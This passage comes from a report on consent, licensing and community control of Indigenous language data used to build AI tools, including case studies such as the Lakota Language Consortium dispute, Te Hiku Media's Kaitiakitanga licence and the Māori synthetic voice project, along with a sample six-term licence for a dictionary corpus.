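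A company can answer several of these questions with a well-written policy page. The fourth is the easiest to satisfy because it groups FAIR, a general standard for scientific data, with the Indigenous frameworks. A company could truthfully report that it follows FAIR without having done anything about consent.

The sixth question, probably the hardest, is how the company verifies that its speakers have "the mandate and authority to share or verify information". An adequate answer would go beyond "We work closely with native speakers" and name the body that gave the mandate, if that body agrees to be named. It would also say when the body gave the mandate and what it authorised, since permission to check translations is different from permission to supply recordings. The answer should mention any other body that claims authority over the language and what that body said, and explain what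 happens if the mandate ends, for instance after an election. If the company left the language out because it could not establish who had authority, that is also a good answer.

The second question is nearly as hard because it concerns material that anyone can legally copy. A good answer would list each website and collection, and give its copyright status and the community's permission separately. A missionary's word list from 1890, for example, would be listed as out of copyright but without community permission. Companies that say they cannot do this for 1,000 languages could do it for 50 and publish models for those. That would still be more than most communities have been offered.

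Companies don't have to answer these questions. The questions work best as a condition for the first meeting, when the company wants something and the community has not yet given anything away. Pine also advises communities to take their time and settle their own goals first. The Council's checklist *Check Before You Tech* is meant to help with that.

### When it is unclear who speaks for the language

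The procedure so far assumes that the right body exists and that nobody disputes its role. The Lakota language has several such bodies because it is spoken in a number of Native nations in North and South Dakota, including the Standing Rock, Cheyenne River, Rosebud and Oglala Sioux Tribes, and each has its own elected council.

The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit organisation, spent years recording elders and publishing dictionaries and textbooks. In May 2022 the Standing Rock council voted to banish the consortium from its reservation, as NBC News reported the following month. Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher whose grandmother had recorded for the consortium, objected that it held the copyright in materials made from elders' knowledge and sold them back to Lakota people. The consortium replied that it held copyright in its publications and claimed no ownership of the language.

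Legally, the consortium had a point, since publishers ordinarily hold the copyright in what they publish, and Lakota speakers and teachers had willingly taken part in its work. But under the Expert Mechanism's reading, an elder can agree to be recorded but cannot consent for the Lakota people. If the parties had settled at the start who would hold the copyright, who would get copies and what schools would pay, they would at least have argued about these terms before the recordings were made.

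An AI company could easily run into the same problem if it licensed textbooks from a publisher in the consortium's position. It would have a valid copyright licence and perhaps the goodwill of one council, but another council would firmly oppose it. Standing Rock's vote applies only to its own reservation, while a model released to the public would also reach Rosebud and Pine Ridge.

The most workable rule is to get consent from the community the material came from. A neighbouring council cannot consent to the use of another community's recordings. If a model is supposed to represent the language as a whole, the company should ask every body that governs part of it. If one refuses, the company should leave out its material and name the model after the communities that agreed. This is an imperfect solution for people who object to any Lakota chatbot, since the communities share most of their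 vocabulary. For ordinary words, it would be hard to justify letting one council stop another from building a tool for its own children. For restricted words, a refusal from any community should be enough to prevent their use, because disclosure by one exposes all of them.

Company databases are a poor guide to whom to ask for consent. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, point out that engineers tend to define a community by who speaks a language fluently, and to treat a language as having clear borders and a standard code. People can be strongly attached to a language that none of them speaks fluently any more. Colonial borders also divide communities, such as Hausa speakers in Nigeria and Niger. A three-letter language code therefore identifies only a body of text, and someone still has to find out which people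 and institutions to ask about it.

Elders and councils in the same community can disagree. Governments imposed or reshaped many councils, and some people regard ceremonial leaders as the only proper authority on language. The Expert Mechanism says the people should settle such tensions themselves, under their own laws. It also warns that some communities' governing structures may be male-dominated, and wants women, young people and people with disabilities to take part. A company should not choose between the elders and the council, especially on the basis of which one consents.

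While the argument continues, the company should not train on the 360 members-only entries, even if the council approves, because the community can still agree later. For the 2,600 open entries, which strangers can already learn in class, an elected council's decision after a fair hearing is normally enough.

Speakers who live elsewhere raise the opposite difficulty, because companies can find them easily but councils may forget them. A fluent speaker in a city 500 kilometres away may answer an advert for "language experts" and be paid by the hour to write sentences for an AI company. The speaker is free to take the work, and writing "the bus is late" harms nobody. But living elsewhere gives them no extra authority over the members' entries. Khani argues in *Data repurposing, algorithmic bias and Indigenous privacy in the age of AI* that consulting a few individuals is not the same as dealing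 with a nation, and proposes collective consent alongside individual consent.

In return, the community has a duty to include members who live elsewhere. The Expert Mechanism asks for special attention to people who have moved to urban areas or lost their land. In some communities most members live away, and a decision that a few dozen residents make without them will be open to challenge for years. Evening meetings that members can join online cost little.

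### When the purpose changes

Even when the right people consent to one use, their consent may not cover later ones. The Havasupai Tribe in Arizona approved a diabetes study in the early 1990s, but researchers then used the data, without consent, for published work on inbreeding, migration and schizophrenia, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre. In Canada, a researcher took 883 vials of blood from Nuu-chah-nulth people who had agreed to an arthritis study, then used the samples for years in unrelated research, including work on migration that contradicted the Nuu-chah-nulth account of creation.

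Sámi text collections pose the same problem for language. Researchers at the Arctic University of Norway and the Sámi Parliament have spent years gathering texts for linguistic research and for tools such as spelling checkers. Some of the texts are open, and others are available only on restricted terms. In *The Ethical Question* (2024), Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, who work on these tools, question the use of such corpora for large language models. They object that developers ignore the rights attached to texts and feed models material that the developers cannot read. They also argue that web text is a poor guide to the current written norm, and that more and more of it comes from other models.

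Suppose a Sámi novelist gave a book to such a collection 15 years ago to improve a spelling checker. The checker uses the novel to learn which word forms exist, and then helps people write their own sentences. A language model trained on the same file writes sentences itself, perhaps in something like the novelist's style and perhaps badly, and people learning the language may copy its sentences. The novelist agreed to help people write, and may feel quite differently about a machine that writes for them.

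The argument is convincing for a change as large as that one. Asking every author again for each new version of the spelling checker would be excessive. Cases between these two are harder, such as a search engine that uses a language model to interpret questions. Going back to authors is also expensive, and some of them will have died. A collection can avoid much of this by listing in the original agreement which uses are included, which are excluded, and who decides about new ones. If an old agreement does not mention AI, the collection should assume it does not cover generating text or imitating a voice.

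*Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron, 2024) includes collective consent, limits on what anyone collects, and labels that show origin and authorship among the features of a good data-sharing protocol. The labels make the other two last, because someone who opens the novelist's file fifteen years later may never have met anyone who remembers the agreement, and will only know its limits if they are attached to the file.

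### Vague, unenforceable and open to a veto

The charge of vagueness is partly true. The Expert Mechanism concedes that guidelines on consent are often imprecise about when consultation should begin and what happens if a people says no. The teacher cannot determine from CARE alone whether the 360 members-only entries may go into a business account. Vague guidance is also easier to misuse. The First Nations Information Governance Centre registered OCAP as a trademark after finding that researchers and others were distorting it.

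Defenders of OCAP reply that its flexibility is deliberate. The Centre calls OCAP neither a doctrine nor a prescription, because each First Nation interprets it according to its own laws and expectations, and insists that nobody can treat it as a checklist. This is a good reason to keep the principles general, but a community still has good reason to write more specific rules of its own. A single page that names the deciding body, its threshold for consent and the material that is never available would answer most of a company's questions. Peoples in at least ten countries in the Americas have written consent protocols of this kind, mostly for land and development. The principles also set at least one clear limit, since no reading of any of them allows a company to take recordings without asking.

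Critics are largely right that nobody enforces these arrangements. The Expert Mechanism found that in Russia only international companies followed a regional procedure for assessing the effects of projects on Indigenous peoples, because regulation was lacking and it was unclear who could represent those peoples. In Canada, access to information law overrode any agreement between a First Nation and a federal department.

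Proponents can answer that a community doesn't need a regulator to control recordings it holds. A company cannot train on a file it never received, so it has to negotiate for any it wants. Principles also gain force when people with money or authority adopt them. For example, a funder can refuse to pay for a corpus that lacks collective consent, or a contract can require an IEEE provenance record. These measures work for recordings the community still holds, but barely help with those already online or in distant archives.

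Consent means little if a people cannot stop a project by refusing, and for ceremonial language the community needs a veto. People who fear a veto usually have in mind a small group blocking something that everyone else wants. The Expert Mechanism replies that arguing over a "veto" detracts from the purpose of consent, which is to let either side negotiate changes to the proposal, but this reply dismisses the need for a veto too quickly.

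Experience with land suggests that refusals stop fewer projects than critics fear. According to submissions to the Expert Mechanism, Colombia held around 156 consultations between 1991 and 2012. Indigenous peoples opposed about three in ten, yet 95 per cent of projects reached what one submission called favourable outcomes. If both figures describe the same projects, at least a quarter met opposition and still went ahead in some form. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different submissions and it isn't clear whom the outcomes favoured.

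The worry about a faction is more serious, because nothing in the frameworks stops a council from using its authority against members it dislikes. It helps to agree on a threshold in advance and to give dissenters the right to have their views recorded and reviewed, but narrowing the request often works better. If one family objects to 30 example sentences that mention its ancestors, the committee can remove them and let the other 2,570 open entries go ahead.

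## Writing a licence for a language corpus

Once the right people have agreed to share the 2,600 open entries, they still have to settle what the recipient may do with them and what happens if it uses them in any other way. A licence records those terms.

### Why CC0 and CC BY do not fit

The quickest choice is a ready-made open licence, which gives everybody the same permission in advance. The best-known ones come from Creative Commons, an American non-profit. With CC0, the owner gives up every right that the law allows them to give up, while CC BY mainly requires users to credit the owner. Te Arawhiti, a New Zealand government office for relations with Māori, has used CC BY for its website, and explains that people may reuse the text "for any purpose, even commercially". For a language corpus, this permission would include training a chatbot and selling it to the people whose language it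 is.

The permission is also permanent. A school that published its entries under CC BY could take the file down the next day, but anyone who had downloaded it could go on using and sharing it.

CC BY covers only the rights that the licensor has authority to grant. If a teacher applied it to all 3,000 entries in the dictionary, the community would therefore not consider the 40 ceremonial entries released, but a developer who saw the CC BY mark would assume that the licence covered them. The licence also does not restrict uses that need no permission. If training is fair use in the United States, a company there could train on the dictionary without crediting anyone.

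In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) tell a story in which four African researchers and their partners spend months building data for 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company then turns the data into a translation tool that local schools and start-ups can't afford. Okorie and Omino drew the story from conversations with people in the field and name no real company, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but nothing in CC0 would prevent it.

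Funders often choose the licence before a project begins. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, reports that funders of African datasets typically require CC0, so a language programme should ask about this before it accepts a grant. One project collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, with English translations, but never released them because it could not find a licence that would benefit the people who wrote them.

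An open licence is a sensible choice for a community that wants its everyday words in as many apps as possible and does not mind who builds them, but it is never suitable for restricted entries.

### The alternatives

Te Hiku Media has a separate version of its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence for each product. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers Kaituhi, an app that transcribes recordings in Māori and New Zealand English. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the programming interface through which Kaituhi and other software use Te Hiku's speech tools. Both are about a page long, and Te Hiku says the licence will change over time.

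Okorie and Omino developed the Nwulite Obodo licence in 2024 for African datasets. It resembles a Creative Commons licence but puts extra duties on users in rich countries. As of April 2026, Tarkowski knew of only one corpus released under it, a set of recordings in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. People who helped create the corpus chose the licence in workshops.

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu et al., 2025) presents a two-part licence. Researchers get the corpus under CC BY-NC-SA, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, forbids commercial use and makes users release any adapted versions on the same terms. Companies need a separate commercial contract. The first corpus under the licence is ten hours of isiXhosa, a South African language, read aloud by eight people.

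Mozilla Data Collective is a platform for sharing datasets, and each provider chooses or writes the licence. According to the Mozilla Foundation, an early version opened on 17 September 2025 with more than 300 datasets in 286 languages. The foundation has since turned the platform into a separate British social enterprise.

kiyânaw, a Canadian platform for learning and transcribing Indigenous languages, has the strictest rules on AI. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) are an agreement with the platform's users, not a licence for a downloadable corpus, but a community writing such a licence could borrow several of their clauses.

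### Who may use the data

Te Hiku's Papa Reo licence restricts access according to the user's purpose. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the uses the licence forbids: surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data, and anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Anyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement to avoid these uses.

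Te Hiku exists to promote the Māori language, yet its Kaituhi terms ban building Māori corpora. The ban stops a competitor from running thousands of hours of Māori radio through Te Hiku's recogniser and training a rival model on the transcripts. AI companies restrict the use of their output for much the same reason. Read literally, the Kaituhi terms have the same drawback for small users as the companies' terms, because a tribe that transcribed its own archive with Kaituhi could not train a model on the transcripts without Te Hiku's approval.

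The licences for Te Hiku products also differ in who is guardian of the recordings. In Kaituhi, the person who uploads a recording remains its guardian and decides who else in the workspace may use it. In Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings that users share and may use them to improve its models.

The two African licences treat users differently depending on where they are based. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, the extra duties apply to users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income. Tarkowski notes that this leaves out China, home to several of the largest AI companies. Rajab and colleagues waive the Esethu fee for African companies, which they define as those registered and headquartered in Africa, or those elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African. A multinational's subsidiary in Nairobi might therefore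 pay nothing.

Sorting users by country would work badly for most of the peoples in this report. A First Nation in Canada, a Māori tribe and a Pueblo in New Mexico are all in high-income countries, so under the Nwulite Obodo rule a neighbouring community using the corpus would owe the same kind of benefit as OpenAI. A community in a rich country should instead name the groups it favours, such as its own members, their schools and other peoples who speak the language.

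*Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (Taiuru, 2021) adapts Te Hiku's early text into separate versions for tribes, sub-tribes, families and other Māori bodies. Each version lets people use and distribute the data freely with the licence attached, but not sell it or use it commercially. These terms would suit songs for a school, but they are too loose for the 360 members-only entries, because anyone could pass those on for free.

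Mozilla Data Collective gives providers the most detailed control over access. They can limit downloads to certain types of user, and since June 2026 they have been able to approve requests individually (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Whether a model counts as part of the data

A licence can set detailed terms for a dictionary and still not cover a model trained on it. The share-alike versions of the Creative Commons licences, such as CC BY-NC-SA, require users to share "adapted material" on the same terms, but only where the adaptation needs permission under copyright law. CC BY has no such rule. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a guide from CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, gives a similar definition of adapted material for the licence it describes. It is unsettled whether a trained model is an adaptation in this sense. If it is not, a company that complied with every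 other term could keep the model to itself.

The Esethu licence has the same gap. Its research terms cover anyone who will "remix, transform, or build upon" the recordings but do not mention models. Rajab and colleagues publicly released speech recognisers trained on the isiXhosa corpus, so developers could soon get much of the corpus's value from those models instead.

Te Hiku's Papa Reo licence expressly extends guardianship to the data, the models derived from the data, and the tools made from both. The kiyânaw terms go further. They prohibit anyone from using the platform's content to train, fine-tune, evaluate, "retrieve-augment" or otherwise inform an AI system without the prior written consent of the community and of every individual contributor. Retrieval means giving a chatbot a searchable copy of a text to consult while it answers. It involves no training, so a company under a licence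 that banned only training could load all 2,600 entries into its product without breaching the licence.

If a licence requires the consent of every contributor and names nobody to decide in a dead contributor's place, the death of one speaker out of 30 prevents the other 29 from ever approving a use they want. A community copying this clause should add a provision that names that person.

### Payment

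Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, a user in a rich country must pay royalties or provide another benefit, such as access to computers, training or a share in the work, before using the data. The provider chooses which, so the licence suits communities with different needs, but Tarkowski thinks it needs more examples of how this would work. Such examples would help a language committee that has never priced a corpus negotiate with a more experienced company.

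Careful readers disagree about what commercial use the licence allows. Okorie and Omino write that users in Africa and other developing countries may use a dataset commercially only outside those regions. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. Anyone adopting the licence should have a lawyer read the legal text and settle this point in writing.

The Esethu contract requires all income from the corpus to be spent on more recordings in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, another African language. This is a good rule, because it prevents an argument about who deserves the money and gives speakers paid work. The accompanying forecast is much less convincing. Rajab and colleagues project that the corpus could grow from 10 hours to 893 in a year, with monthly income that starts at 1 per cent of the original cost and rises by 20 per cent each quarter. At those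 rates, a year's income would be about 16 per cent of the original cost, enough to record roughly another hour and a half at the original price. Reaching 893 hours would require income hundreds of times higher or far cheaper recording.

Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* reports that Mozilla Data Collective introduced paid datasets on 30 July and that providers set the price and licence terms. Few buyers will compete for a language with several hundred speakers, so a fixed payment on signing is worth more to most communities than a share of future sales.

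### Withdrawal and remedy

The Nwulite Obodo licence is irrevocable for users in developing countries who keep to its terms, so, as under CC BY, a community that changed its mind could not withdraw their permission. The licence ends automatically if a user breaks it, but the user gets it back by correcting the breach within 30 days. That is reasonable for a missing credit but makes little sense for unauthorised training, which nobody can correct.

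The research part of the Esethu licence is permanent too, because it uses a Creative Commons text. On kiyânaw, the platform's permission ends when a contributor deletes the material, except for a short period for backups. A community can also ask kiyânaw to remove something that a single member uploaded, which none of the AI companies' consumer terms offers.

Te Hiku's most effective remedy is to refuse further requests, which it can do because users of Papa Reo send recordings to its tools and never receive the model. A community that hands over a file cannot cut off access this way, so it has to find the breach, prove it and pay a lawyer.

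Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Terms of Service* (2025) also limit legal action by requiring data providers to settle disputes through individual arbitration and give up class actions. OpenAI's terms include the same arrangement, which suits collective claims badly. The Mozilla terms date from 20 November 2025, and a provider should check whether the new social enterprise has replaced them.

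| | Who may use the data | Are models covered? | Payment | Withdrawal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Anyone | Only if copyright law treats them as adaptations, and then only credit is due | None | No | Permission ends on breach; 30 days to correct |
| Kaitiakitanga (Papa Reo) | People whose purposes fit Māori customs and who sign | Yes | No price in the licence | Te Hiku controls access | Loss of access; claim under the signed agreement |
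| Nwulite Obodo | Anyone, with extra duties in high-income countries | Only if they are adaptations | Money or another benefit before use, from high-income countries | No | Permission ends on breach; 30 days to correct |
| Esethu | Researchers; companies by separate contract | Not mentioned | Fee, waived for African companies | Not for research use | Permission ends on breach; contract claim against companies |
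| Mozilla Data Collective | Whoever the provider approves | Depends on the provider's licence | Provider sets the price | Depends on the provider's licence | Individual arbitration with the platform |
| kiyânaw | The platform's users | Yes, with a ban on any AI use without consent | Free for learners and communities | Yes, by contributor or community | Suspension or ban |

No single row of the table has everything the teacher's community needs, so the community will have to combine several. It should not copy Te Hiku's wording, which is under copyright and may not be reused without Te Hiku's approval. A better place to start is the 2024 guide to writing a stewardship licence by Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku.

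### Labels and access levels

Only someone with the legal right to license a recording can grant a licence for it. If the copyright has expired or belongs to someone else, a community can attach Traditional Knowledge Labels instead. These digital tags explain where material in a public collection comes from and how people should treat it. Local Contexts, the organisation that manages the system, supplies standard labels, and each community adapts them to its own protocols.

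The best-known example concerns the Passamaquoddy, a people of Maine and New Brunswick. In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy speakers and singers on wax cylinders, which are among the first field recordings. The Library of Congress holds the cylinders and now shows the community's labels beside the recordings. Through the labels, the Passamaquoddy ask listeners to credit them and to use the recordings for education, not commercially.

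Kukutai is clear that the labels have no legal force, and describes them as a resource for institutions that want to do the right thing. A company would break no law by ignoring the non-commercial label. The labels also appear on a catalogue page, so a crawler that copies only the sound file does not copy them. They are still worth having, because a curator in Washington can't be expected to know Passamaquoddy protocol, and a visible notice makes it harder for a company to argue later that it did not know the material was sensitive. The related set for biological and cultural data includes a label for material in which several communities have rights, which would help with a language that several councils share.

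Archives control the files, so they can restrict access as well as attach notices. The Endangered Languages Archive in Berlin separates material open to everyone, material for registered users, and material that needs the depositor's permission. AIATSIS also restricts material by gender and ceremonial status. Access levels only determine who can open a file, and someone with authorised access to the 360 members-only entries could still paste them into a chatbot. A corpus therefore also needs a licence that governs what people do with the files they open.

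SIKU's *Understanding Project Stewardship* shows how software can join the two. SIKU is an app that Inuit and other Indigenous people use to record what they see on the land and ice. A research project gets a licence to use a post only if both the project and the person who wrote the post have agreed. A similar rule for the dictionary could require the contributor and the language committee to approve an entry before it leaves the archive.

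### Google's voice for Maps and the UNESCO data commons

Google has made a voice for Maps that speaks English with a New Zealand accent and pronounces Māori place names correctly. Rainsford's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* explains that Google worked with Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, and used public data from the New Zealand Geographic Board. The Commission will at first be the kaitiaki, or guardian, of the Māori word list. In the longer term, Google plans to have a wider group of custodians, so that Māori academics, researchers and communities can use the data and benefit from it.

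This is a real concession from a company of Google's size, because the word list has a guardian outside the company. It was also an easy case, since place names are on road signs and the voice speaks English. Rainsford, who runs Google's New Zealand business, gives none of the contract's terms. Guardianship of the word list need not extend to the voice model, and the announcement mentions neither payment nor a right to withdraw the list. The Commission is also a government body, while Māori knowledge belongs to more than 100 tribes, so the planned custodian group matters more than the first guardian. Another community offered the same deal should ask for a date by which such a group will exist.

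The other arrangement, a data commons, is still only a proposal. Communities would jointly run a pool of language and cultural data and set the conditions for its use. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) describes a meeting that UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, held in New York on 22 September 2026. The meeting's conclusions, which UNESCO published on 21 October, favour this arrangement. The GovLab's Open Data Policy Lab is running a six-month programme of online training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects.

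None of this binds Microsoft or anyone else. AIthropology Lab notes that a technology company helped call a discussion about the terms on which companies should get data, alongside communities with far less money and bargaining power. A small programme could still benefit from the mentoring, particularly if it wants to write its own licence, but it should first find out whether taking part involves sharing any data.

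A commons would help most where a community is too small to manage requests alone. Tarkowski argues that a licence like Nwulite Obodo needs a trusted institution to handle access and check that users keep their promises. Ten language programmes could share one administrator and one lawyer. They would still need separate rules for each corpus, because a story that one people shares openly may be restricted among another.

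### Six terms for the example dictionary

The draft below is for a company that wants to build a vocabulary tutor from the open entries. In this example, the language committee signs it, as the body the community has chosen. The file leaves out the 400 restricted entries, because withholding a word protects it better than any clause can.

1. This licence covers the 2,600 entries in the attached file and nothing else. If the company finds a restricted word in the file, it will delete the entry, tell the committee and not use it.
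2. The company may use the entries only to build and test the vocabulary tutor named here. Any other use needs the committee's written consent, and no reply means no.
3. Everything the company makes from the entries falls under this licence, including models, generated sentences and searchable copies. The company will keep these separate from its other models and will not give them to anyone else.
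4. The company will pay a fixed sum on signing and another each year, pay speakers by the hour to check the tutor, and give the community free use of it and a copy of all corrections.
5. The licence lasts three years, and the committee may end it sooner with 60 days' notice. When it ends, the company will delete the entries and everything covered by term 3, and confirm this in writing.
6. If the company breaks term 2 or 3, the licence ends at once and the company pays an agreed sum. It has 30 days to correct any other breach. The committee may have an expert inspect the company's records once a year. The community's chosen law and court apply, and it gives up none of its powers or rights.

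Terms 3 and 5 depend on each other. Nobody can remove a dictionary from a general chatbot that has been trained on it, so a promise to delete works only if the company has kept that training in a separate part that it can delete. Rajab and colleagues trained an existing speech model on isiXhosa by changing only a small fraction of its weights, called an adapter. The model has a separate adapter for each language. A company could train an adapter on the dictionary in the same way and delete it when the licence ends. This fails if the company has published the adapter, so term 3 forbids passing it on.

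The agreed sum in term 6 means the committee does not have to prove the value of its loss in court. The sum has to be a fair estimate of that loss, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce one that amounts to a punishment. The cost of recording and checking the entries again would be a defensible starting point.

A company that trains one huge model on everything will probably not sign this licence for 2,600 entries, because it could not honour term 3. A university or a small education company might. If a large company refuses, the community can accept the refusal or offer to release the open entries permanently for a higher price.

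### Courts, researchers and scrapers

No court appears to have interpreted the Kaitiakitanga, Nwulite Obodo or Esethu licences, so nobody can be sure how a judge would read them. A California court would find terms like "tikanga" or "equitable benefit" hard to apply. But it is well established that a licence can carry enforceable conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of a free software licence could infringe copyright.

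A familiar licence can also permit more than the licensor expects. In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), a publisher had released school materials under CC BY-NC-SA, the licence that Esethu uses for research. FedEx charged schools to copy them. The court found no breach, because the schools' own use was non-commercial and they could hire someone to do the copying. A university might make the same argument after paying an AI company to train a model on an Esethu corpus. A signed contract can resolve uncertain wording by defining it, as the six terms try to do. It can also cover single words and bare lists, which copyright does not protect.

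The complaint about researchers is stronger. Rules like kiyânaw's apply to academics and hobbyists as much as to companies, and a doctoral student with three years of funding may not be able to wait for a committee that meets twice a year. It can also be unlawful to combine two corpora whose licences have different share-alike terms. Okorie and Omino accept that each new licence adds to the confusion.

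These licences can still allow research. Researchers pay no fee under Esethu. The University of Otago gives its research staff and students free use of Kaituhi once they have filled in a form and been approved. Tarkowski considers this kind of friction useful because it makes users contact the people behind the data. That only helps if someone answers, so a committee that adopts the six terms should publish how long it takes to reply, and could approve common requests, such as counting verb forms, in advance.

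Licences do very little against scrapers. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who misuse it, and they want governments to set a standard for all AI developers. The law gives a community only limited help against a company that never accepted its terms. The practical answer is to release the file only to people who have signed the licence. A licence can't control copies that crawlers have already taken, but it can protect corrected sentences, new recordings and later editions, which a company building a good language tutor would want most.

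## Keeping the recordings and the model under community control

A licence works only if the other side keeps its promises. A community that stores its own recordings and runs its own software depends less on those promises, but it has to pay for the machines and find people to look after them. The cost is small for much of what the teacher wants from the dictionary, but not for a chatbot that talks freely in the language.

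### Four places to keep the data

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, builds Māori language tools. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (2026), he defines sovereign AI as "keeping the technology within your own environment". Few communities have such an environment ready, so most will choose among these:

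| Where the data and model sit | Cost | Skill needed | Quality | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account with an AI company | Free, or about $20 a month | None | The best general models, but uneven in small languages | Company staff and contractors in some circumstances |
| Business contract | Usually a monthly fee per user or a charge for use | Someone to manage accounts and settings | The same models | Company staff in fewer circumstances; the organisation's administrators |
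| Rented server | A few dollars for a small database; graphics cards by the hour for training | Someone comfortable with web software | Depends on the open model and the community's own data | People with a password; potentially the hosting company and the courts of its country |
| The community's own machines | Perhaps a few thousand dollars for a computer with a good graphics card, plus repairs | Someone to install, update and back up | As for a rented server, within the limits of the card | Only people the community lets in |

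Renting can be very cheap. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. The idea came from a WhatsApp group about the language. A member with a technical background, who was not a web developer, built the site with AI coding tools and stored the data in Firebase, Google's online database service. The technology cost less than US$20 in total, including the web address. So far 77 translators and four reviewers have produced 12,124 English-Hula sentence pairs. Members in the cities pay into a prize pool, which gives village translators 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate the whole corpus would cost about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars.

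Olewale and colleagues place the project at the top of their five-level scale of community involvement because Hula people started, designed and run it and govern its data. That fairly describes who makes the decisions, but the sentences are stored on Google's computers, so the community lacks the physical possession required under OCAP. Giving up possession seems sensible for everyday sentences translated from English, but it would be a poor choice for the 40 ceremonial entries.

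Encryption can make rented storage safer. If the community encrypts a recording on its own computer before uploading it, and only the community has the key, the hosting company cannot read the file. A model on the same server cannot read it either, so encryption protects an archive but does not help with transcription.

Keeping everything at home reduces the risk of disclosure but increases the risk of loss. Somebody can steal the only laptop, or its disk can fail. The community needs at least three copies, one in another building, and two people who know the passwords. It should also check whether its computers upload files automatically. Many laptops copy the documents folder to Microsoft's or Apple's servers, so the teacher's 400 restricted entries may already be there even if nobody has used a chatbot.

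### Speech tools

Te Hiku Media is the best-known example of a community organisation that runs everything itself. NVIDIA, which supplies Te Hiku's chips, describes how this began in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. In 2013 elders agreed to put the station's archive online. The global video platforms required uploaders to sign over certain rights, so Te Hiku built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). It holds about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century, and around 20 Māori radio stations now use it. In the slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Keoni Mahelona (2022), Te Hiku's chief technology officer, suggests that other peoples start a radio station but keep its data off "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook.

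Transcribing the archive by hand took too much time, so in 2016 Te Hiku turned to speech recognition. It explained the purpose to elders first, and they came to the station to read phrases aloud. That was too slow, and the software also needed recordings of children and second-language learners, so Te Hiku launched a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech (recordings with matching text). According to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), Te Hiku promised to guard the recordings while the speakers kept ownership. It then used them to adapt an open speech model from Mozilla.

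NVIDIA reports that Te Hiku's later models transcribe Māori with 92 per cent accuracy, and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82 per cent. If accuracy means the share of words the software gets right, a 1,500-word interview would contain about 120 mistakes in Māori and 270 in mixed speech. A person still has to correct the transcript, but that is much quicker than typing it all. NVIDIA has an interest in a good result and does not describe the test recordings, but its Māori figure implies an error rate of 8 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Te Hiku's researchers published in 2024.

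Te Hiku trains its models on eight NVIDIA A100 data-centre chips in what Mahelona calls a "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling building", so the recordings never have to leave. Mahelona's slides list $15 million in funding, without specifying the currency. A language committee with a small grant can't match that, but it can get the elders' agreement before starting a recording campaign, as Te Hiku did.

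Building a synthetic voice took far less material. Te Hiku already had one, but in a northern dialect. University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice* discusses what the tribes of Waikato or Maniapoto could do if they wanted their own. Keegan and his master's student Kingsley Eng built one with Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher who agreed to be its speaker. A May 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, reposted by Telkom University (2026), gives the details.

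Katipa first recorded 4.5 hours of speech by reading passages from books. She then read a list of sentences and rare words from a Māori linguist, which brought the total to 7 hours 45 minutes after cleaning. Vowel length changes meaning in Māori. For example, *keke* means "cake", *kēkē* means "armpit" and *kekē* means "to creak". Eng therefore converted the text into a description of its sounds before training, using an open tool whose Māori rules the team adapted. Eng tried three open systems and chose Piper, which can run offline on a local machine.

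The voice has a word error rate of 6.78 per cent. Testers usually calculate this rate for a synthetic voice by transcribing its speech and comparing the transcript with the original text. The rate measures whether the words are clear, but not whether the dialect sounds right, so a professional evaluator of Māori rated the voice's pronunciation, naturalness and expressiveness throughout the work. The team also played human and synthetic speech to 68 fluent speakers, who told them apart 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives, and a few of those relatives got it wrong.

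A voice model that can fool the speaker's own family needs a guardian. Keegan thinks ordinary intellectual property law makes Katipa the owner of the voice, but that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. He has not released the model to the public and is talking to the three tribes Katipa belongs to, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, about taking over its guardianship. In September 2025, the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) reported that the voice was expected to be ready in a couple of months. The talks were still going on in May 2026, so another community would do well to start such talks before making its first recording.

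The money came from outside too. Google gave an unrestricted sum that the university calls substantial but is not allowed to disclose, which let Keegan pay Katipa fairly. Catalyst IT, a company in Wellington, donated web hosting and computing for a year. Whoever becomes guardian will have to pay for these after that, which should be manageable because the voice can run on a single computer.

### Why a home-made chatbot is harder

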